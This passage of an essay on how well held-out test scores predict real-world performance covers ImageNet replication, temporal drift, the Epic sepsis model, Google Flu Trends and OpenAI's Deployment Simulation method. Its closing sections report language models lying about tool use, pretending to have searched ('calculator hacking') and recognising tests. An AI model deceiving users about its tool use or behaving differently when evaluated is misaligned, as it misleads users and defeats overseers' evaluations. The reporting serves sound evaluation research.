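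The emulator's average temperatures and their variability were both wrong, so it misestimated the frequency even of heatwaves that occur about once a decade, although 100 years of training data would contain about ten of them. For heatwaves in France that occur about once in 2,000 years, its estimate was right only because the curve of its estimates happened to cross the true curve there. A check at that point alone would have made the emulator seem reliable.

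The same emulator was still useful for short forecasts. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side and used the emulator to predict which were heading for a heatwave. They duplicated those, stopped others and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The method accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, using roughly a hundredth of the usual computation for the rarest events. They counted only weather simulated by PlaSim, so emulator errors could make the search less efficient without biasing the result.

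## How well a held-out score predicts results on new data and real tasks

Most developers don't know which cases their data lack, so they can't do what the cyclone researchers did, but they can compare a held-out score with results on data from another source. An early comparison came from a handwriting-recognition competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Census workers wrote the training samples, and high-school students wrote the official test samples. According to Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, systems with less than 1 percent error on held-out writing by the census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later rearranged the samples into the MNIST benchmark, with both groups of writers in both the training and the test set. This made the two sets alike, so the test no longer measured how well a system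 handled a new group of writers.

### A test set rebuilt from its recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to collect new data with no such difference. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran existing models on 10,000 new photographs.

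Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. Chance could explain only about one point. The ranking, however, hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Since the slope is above 1, better models' scores dropped slightly less on the new test set. If years of reusing the old test set had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most.

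Recht and colleagues suspected the choice of photographs instead. For each candidate, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They then built three test sets from the same candidates and removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
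| At least 70 percent agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

One step in cleaning the data makes the three sets differ by 14 points. The gap between the best and nearly the worst of the neural networks that Recht and colleagues tested was no larger than that.

The matched set was also less well matched than it seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured share who accepted it was noisy. Suppose a pool of candidates contains 900 hard photographs, which 60 percent of people would accept, and 100 easy ones, which 90 percent would accept. About 36 of the hard ones and 39 of the easy ones will get exactly nine votes out of ten. In a pool with the proportions reversed, about 4 hard and 349 easy ones will. The photographs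 with nine votes are therefore harder, on average, in the first pool. The real pools differed too, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered their photographs for quality, whereas the new candidates came straight from Flickr.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers whether each photograph matched its label. On average, 85.2 percent said yes for the original ImageNet set and 80.7 percent for the new one. An earlier measurement had put the new set two points higher. After correcting for the bias in that earlier measurement, they could not explain 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point drop in model accuracy on the new set.

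Most of the drop thus came from an unintended difference in how the test was rebuilt. This reflects better on the models, but it counts against treating a held-out score as a fixed property of a task, since a careful team followed a documented procedure and still produced a noticeably harder test. Developers who collect data for a new task seldom have even a documented procedure to compare with their future cases.

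### Accuracy on the line

Models that score higher on held-out data often score higher on data from a different source too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each on both types of data. In many of their comparisons, the results lay close to a line after the accuracies were rescaled. For 162 models that classify land use in satellite images, the line explained 98 percent of the variation, even though the new images were taken several years later and the researchers scored each model on its worst region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

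Recht and colleagues had proposed a simple explanation of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each model has a single skill, s, and classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The model's accuracy on the whole set is then

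Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to a model's accuracy, which statisticians call moving to the probit scale, gives a linear function of s. Another test set has a different μ and σ, but each model's s is the same on both sets, so plotting models' rescaled accuracies on one set against those on the other gives points on a line. For example, suppose every image has difficulty 0 in the old set and 0.3 in the new one. A model with skill 1 drops from 84 to 76 percent, and a model with skill 0.5 drops from 69 to 58 percent. The better model loses less accuracy, and the order stays the same.

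This linear trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data helps developers who only have to choose between models. A developer who wants to know the new accuracy itself needs labelled data from the new source to find the line's slope and intercept. The bounds from domain adaptation theory limit how far the two accuracies can differ but do not predict a trend.

The explanation also assumes that a single number can describe each model's skill. A model that recognises tumours by the shape of the cells and one that uses the colour of a particular hospital's stain may be equally accurate at that hospital, but the same skill value could not describe both of them at other hospitals.

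### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which stained and scanned their slides differently. The task is to detect whether an image contains tumour tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on held-out images from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital.

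Random noise had a similar effect on ordinary photographs. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as real photographs. This agrees with their theory for simple classifiers, which predicts a line if the shift leaves the pattern of variation in the data unchanged except in scale.

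A linear trend across all the new data can also hide subsets where higher held-out accuracy goes with worse results. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell normal images from abnormal ones, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between held-out and new accuracy was +0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. Models with higher held-out accuracy must have gained more on the other 16,000 or so images than they lost on the subset.

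The researchers searched for a subset with a negative correlation using some of the models, then measured the correlation on others to guard against fitting the subset to chance. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subset was not just a collection of hard or mislabelled cases. It also had some medical meaning, since models that improved overall got worse on patients with conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

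The result varied a good deal between datasets. When models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches, the largest subset on which models with higher held-out scores tended to do worse was 250 of 3,929 images. We also can't tell from the search how often a real hospital's patients would resemble such a subset. If they did, the hospital would tend to get a worse model by choosing the one with the higher held-out score.

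*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the regularity is partly a product of which benchmarks researchers use. Popular benchmarks for new conditions tend to leave out harmful changes in spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy without labels and found that they failed on datasets where such shortcuts were strong. The failure disappeared when the researchers tested each category separately, which removed the shortcut.

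Rankings of language models also depend on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reassembled benchmarks with different proportions of subjects and compared each model's rank across the mixes. The ranks differed significantly in 53 percent of comparisons in English and 54 percent in Korean, although the overall order of models stayed broadly similar. A company choosing between two similar models would therefore need to know whether the benchmark's mix of subjects resembles the mix in its own work.

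### Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

Tests at new hospitals or on new photographs show how a model handles a change of place or source. A developer concerned about years of use can test for change over time more directly by training the model on old records and scoring it on more recent ones.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on held-out cases from the training years with their accuracy on cases from later years. Its six tasks included predicting whether a hospital patient would be readmitted within 15 days, sorting news articles by headline, and telling male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits. The yearbook model trained on pictures from before 1970 and was then tested on later ones, with different hairstyles and clothes. For predicting deaths in hospital, which are rare, the researchers replaced accuracy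 with a measure better suited to unequal groups. On average, performance was 20 percent lower in the later years. The researchers tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none closed the gap.

Yao and colleagues wanted a benchmark for methods that cope with change, so they included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually. The 20 percent average therefore excludes tasks on which old models still worked well, and is not an estimate of how fast models usually decay.

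A drop over time can also have two causes. The model may be out of date, or the later cases may be harder for any model. Thomas and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with small language models. They trained a new model on each year of web text in three large collections, the earliest from 2013, and tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the cost of being out of date is

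L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the second term controls for how hard the year itself is. The drop in performance grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test data, and it was larger when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. Developers always face the larger drop, because they have to train on past data.

Part of this change came from how the web pages were collected. Text composition shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, which supplied the pages for all three collections, widened its coverage and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. As with ImageNet, a change in how people gather data can be mistaken for a change in the world.

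Thomas and colleagues then tested 19 finished, openly available language models on twelve sets of tasks, such as classifying patents and answering questions about biomedicine, and calculated each model's accuracy on questions from each year. The older a score was, the worse it predicted the next year's. Using last year's score as the prediction was about a third more accurate than the usual practice of averaging over all past years. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the prediction used a score that was twelve months old instead of one.

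The scores did not always fall on newer data. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers but better on more recent news questions. An old score could therefore overestimate or underestimate performance on newer questions. Several of the question sets end in 2019 or 2020, years before these models were trained, so much of the variation must come from changes in the questions rather than from the models' knowledge being out of date.

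Models become less accurate when the right answer changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, summarises earlier studies of this. In one, eight language models did much worse on medical questions whose accepted answer had changed with new evidence, and often gave the old answer. In another, newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy faster on questions about the period after their release.

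Developers can use these results by relying on a recent score, which forecasts better than a pooled one. This assumes, as Kuznetsov and Mohri had to, that the latest stretch of data resembles the next. Relying on the recent score works when change is gradual, but it would not have helped in the two-regime example.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can have the same held-out score and still behave differently in use, and then the score doesn't help in choosing between them. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the held-out test together do not determine important parts of a model's behaviour. In some of their experiments, they changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial settings and the order of its training data. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out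 data but differed under new conditions, such as when given photographs of the eye from an unfamiliar type of camera.

Agents trained on the video game CoinRun show how training data can leave behaviour in new situations undetermined. In the game, a player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. These agents played well on levels they had not trained on, as long as the coin was in its usual place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it and carried on to the end of the level.

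The training levels rewarded "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally. Even a few levels with the coin somewhere else could have distinguished the two goals, which no number of held-out levels of the same kind could do. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, recommend that evaluators test for plausible shortcuts of this sort. To do so, someone must first think of the shortcut, which is easy for a coin at the end of a level and harder for the stain on a tissue slide.

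### A robot arm that did not move

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether held-out error predicts success on a physical task. The task was for a small robot arm to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. A person guided the arm through the task 225 times. Cowling held out 25 of these demonstrations and trained four kinds of control program on between 12 and 200 of the others. The held-out error was the average difference between the movements a program generated and those the person had made in the same situation. Cowling then tested 82 trained versions on the real task, with 930 attempts in total.

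More demonstrations lowered the held-out error and raised success on the real task. Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations reduced the held-out error by 31 to 40 percent for every kind of program. With a program called ACT, for instance, the arm succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100.

Held-out error no longer looked like a useful predictor when Cowling compared versions trained on the same demonstrations. The table gives rank correlations between held-out error and real success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success and 0 would mean no relation. The program Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations without the idle moments before the person first moved the arm.

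| Program | All versions | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Versions with the same number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The number of demonstrations each version had predicted its success about as well as its held-out error did. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Most versions had only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a weak relation.

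Four versions of SmolVLA were trained on the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their random seed. Their held-out errors were within about 1 percent of one another, but in ten attempts with each version, the arm left its resting position 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

The most common failure in the study was failure to start moving. It ended 47 percent of SmolVLA's attempts and 96 percent of those by Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings. The latter had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Its error covers a shorter stretch of movement than ACT's, so the comparison between programs is not quite fair. Testing on the held-out demonstrations could not expose this failure, because the person always moved the arm. Staying still even improved the score slightly, since it is the correct action in the idle moments at the start. When Cowling removed those moments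 from the training recordings, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse.

Among SmolVLA's attempts in which the arm started moving, held-out error had a correlation of −0.81 with success. SmolVLA and π0.5, the only pair with directly comparable errors, had nearly equal errors after 200 demonstrations. Once the arm started, their success rates were also close, at 71 percent for SmolVLA and 73 percent for π0.5. Over all attempts, including those in which the arm never started, SmolVLA succeeded 38 percent of the time and π0.5 still 73 percent. The held-out test measured skill at the part of the task it contained, much as the next-turn test did for the Manhattan route models.

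The study covers one task and one arm, and the room was dimmer than during the recordings. Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 attempts in the dim room and in 16 of 50 under brighter light. Some of the failures therefore came from an ordinary change in lighting, which held-out recordings from the brighter room also could not reveal.

The choice of error measure also matters. All the programs except ACT learn by removing noise that the training procedure adds to demonstrations, and developers often track their loss on this task using held-out demonstrations. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the movements stayed level or fell, by up to 29 percent. Stopping training when the loss began to rise would have been much too early. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem with perplexity, a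 measure that penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. On familiar data, perplexity correlated closely with a model's performance through training (−0.94). On data from a different distribution, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### Leaderboards for AI agents

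Companies now choose AI agents, language-model systems that plan and use software tools, partly by their rank on public leaderboards. Few studies have tested whether those rankings stay the same on new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see a public ranking, and the organisers also ranked agents on hidden scenarios.

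For planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, so the public ranking was informative, though average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden scenarios. For carrying out tasks, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13. Patel and colleagues rightly treat this figure as only suggestive, because its 95 percent interval runs from −0.64 to +0.45.

Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of ImageNet models largely held under a modest shift, though their study has been cited as evidence that rankings fail. The planning contest differs from the ImageNet study in ways that would produce different results even if agents were no more erratic than image classifiers. The ImageNet models ranged from 21 to 83 percent accuracy, and a test of 10,000 photographs can easily rank models that far apart. Models within half a point of each other did change places, including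 those at the top. In the planning contest, 20 teams shared only eight distinct public scores, so many pairs of teams were tied.

Agents may also be specialised for certain kinds of task. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the low end of that range, an agent's rank on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

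They propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, the correlation between how agents rank on the tested scenarios and how they rank on new ones. They suggest measuring it with a random split of the scenarios, with a different type of equipment (for example, ranking agents on chillers and then on hydraulic pumps), and with reworded tasks that contain irrelevant details. They think passing the random split is only weak evidence for a ranking, but failing it is a serious problem. For individual agents, they propose a score equal to average performance minus penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results. They also state in advance which findings would refute their position, including rank correlations of 0.85 or more on most of these tests. They have not yet run the study or fixed the weights in the score.

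## Records from deployed systems

A deployed model is used on cases that nobody chose as a test, so its records can show changes that the designer of an experiment might not think of, such as a search engine suggesting new phrases to its users or a hospital changing how it records complaints. These records can also cover years of use.

Field records are a poor basis for estimating how often models fail, because researchers and journalists report failures, such as a flu estimate that is double the true figure, more often than successes. Many models have no field record. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, notes that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and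 Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after release.

Performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes they predict, can also distort the record. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents this in 20 of them. The record then shows 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, although the model was right about 40 patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this complicates any later evaluation of the model.

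### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu activity in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness about two weeks late, and Google's estimates were meant to fill the gap. Google's engineers searched 50 million search terms for the best match to 1,152 CDC data points and chose 45. They held out the 2007–08 season as a test, and the model's estimates for that season had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's regional figures.

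The model first failed in 2009, when it missed the swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. The engineers had already removed some search terms by hand, such as those about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with the flu season but are unrelated to flu. Other terms probably also tracked the season rather than flu itself. Flu peaked in the cold months in both the training seasons and the held-out one, so a model that partly detected winter could do well on the held-out season.

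Google revised the model later that year. From late August 2011 to the start of September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Its estimates were more than 50 percent too high in the 2011–12 season and at one point the following winter were more than double the CDC's. Its average error was about one and a half times that of a simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports.

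*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the 2013–14 season, attributes the overestimates at least partly to Google's changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that its search engine had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it returned possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. These features could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Alarmed news coverage may have added to the searches in 2012–13, but it doesn't explain two years of overestimates. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

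The main change was that the same volume of searches now went with less illness. No held-out test on the original data could have shown this, because the search engine changed years later. Comparing the model with a simpler method could have revealed a separate weakness. A 2010 study found that the model was not much more accurate than a projection from two-week-old CDC figures, so much of its high correlation came from how predictable flu is over two weeks. Google could also have corrected many of the later errors by checking each new CDC report, because one week's error predicted the next week's well.

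### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff which patients may be developing it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

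Researchers usually score such models by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan team reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the university from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021). Since 7 percent of stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight alerted patients had it.

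Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on their suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests.

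*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations at other hospitals, so Epic's figures held in some places.

All three kinds of shift may have contributed. New hospitals brought different patients and different rates of sepsis, and the clinical definition changed which patients counted as cases. A larger held-out set with the same billing codes and antibiotic orders would probably have reproduced the good score. But Epic might have found the problem by relabelling its original records with a clinical definition and scoring only the predictions made before treatment. Google's engineers could not have found their problem in the data they had, because it did not reflect the search features added later.

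Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated its live scores for 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases:

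| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

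However, a hospital could not use a good AUC to choose its alert threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more of Michigan's cases. Even with a good AUC, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The results also leave out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The four records cover only two to about 17 months, so the study cannot show how the model's performance will change over a longer period.

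### Ageing in 128 combinations of model and data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied ageing directly by replaying old records. They took 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. On each they trained four standard kinds of model, which makes 128 combinations. For each combination they ran 20,000 trials. In every trial, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year and calculated

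error on data from a later date ÷ error on test data from the time of training,

where the error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

The researchers chose cases that gave little reason to expect problems. Every model explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation at the time of training, and none of the datasets contained an abrupt change. Performance still declined with age in 91 percent of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed quickly. In others, the typical error stayed steady but the predictions became more erratic. On one dataset, a neural network failed after about a year, while a linear model remained accurate throughout.

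Vela and colleagues don't say how large a decline had to be to count towards the 91 percent figure, and the combinations are not independent, since airports share weather and stocks share a market. Their error measure also exaggerates the ageing of models that predict stock prices. If a price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples. One of the four kinds of model, the random forest, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast a price above the highest in its training year.

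Vela and colleagues infer that the causes of ageing lie in the models from the differences between models on the same data. But the data may also have changed in ways that matter to one model and not to another. The study does not separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the stock data, rising prices are a change in the inputs, and a rule such as "tomorrow's price will be close to today's" can remain just as good. For waiting times and flight delays, the relation itself may have changed.

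Every model had passed a held-out test at the time of training, so such a test could not have revealed the ageing. The later data that revealed it came from the same archives, so a developer with several years of records could have tested for ageing in the same way before release.

### Clinical models in 2025 and 2026

Recent hospital studies show why the choice of measure matters. AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the outcome. If a model adds four percentage points to every patient's true risk, its AUC stays the same but its calibration gets worse.

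Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used records from a hospital near Perth, Australia, to train a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it, unchanged, on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The mean AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 for the training period. But the model's average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from nearly zero to 7.4. The hospital had about 208 emergency visits a day, so an average error of under four percentage points per patient, all in one direction, is enough to produce this. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error only to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds.

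Of the inputs, the recorded reason for the visit changed most. Performance was worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. A held-out set from 2016 and 2017 could not have contained that wave, and even on the new data, AUC alone would have hidden much of the wave's effect.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four AI systems in live use at a large healthcare organisation, none of which had been retrained or given new thresholds. None maintained stable performance after validation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any change in AUC was detectable. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. Staff can see missing inputs immediately but may wait a long time for confirmed outcomes. Four anonymous systems in one organisation are too few to show how common this pattern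 is.

Other models have held up well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a test in Hong Kong in which researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and used all ten to predict deaths in intensive care in 2018. The AUC was 0.85 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. However, the test used past records rather than live predictions, and AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which also looked fine in Perth. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports on a model that predicted deaths after surgery while running live in a hospital. Its AUC fell by a statistically significant but modest amount and remained high.

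Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. It found that calibration commonly got worse over one to three years, though it mentions one model whose calibration stayed stable for about three years.

### Forecasting a language model's behaviour from recent conversations

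Field records can also help developers test a model that is not yet in use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a new language model will misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises it, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. The method has five steps:

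1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, label the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
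5. After release, label real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about the results of a web search, across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for the first two releases were retrospective.

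For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It revised them on April 20, after the release, because it had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison baselines, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. OpenAI describes errors in the tail as roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

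| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4.

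### How it compares with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual test is a set of challenging prompts, collected from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, that covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the real rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, which no model produced in response to those prompts, so the test could not detect a change. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the gap was narrower, with Deployment Simulation correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

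A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer than this forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better overall on the preregistered measure. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. Eleven behaviours changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer on 8 of them. These behaviours matter most for a release decision, but a developer learns which ones they are only after release. A forecast of no change can never predict an increase, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

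A random sample of recent traffic contains ordinary requests in the proportions in which users make them, so the share of bad answers in the sample directly estimates their rate in use. A test set of prompts that defeated earlier models does not preserve those proportions, and it may contain nothing that triggers a new model's new faults. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later applied its automatic search to simulated conversations, the search found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, and a fairly common one.

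A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from each of the traditional evaluations as tests.

### Where the errors came from

The team separated errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users asked between two releases. To do this, they had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own period of use. The users' messages were of the same kind as in its real record, so any difference from that record had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the change in what users asked caused limited error.

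One likely cause was that the team had generated answers with different software from that used to serve real users, a mismatch it has since corrected. Agents are harder to test because they edit files and call other programs, and an unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one in only 11.6 percent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

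Comparing the forecast with real use cannot reveal every error, because the same labelling model, with the same instructions, produces both the forecast and the later record. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast can match the later record perfectly even though both rates are half what they should be. Epic's billing codes had a similar effect. Labels for deception also depend partly on the evaluated model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

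### What recent conversations cannot contain

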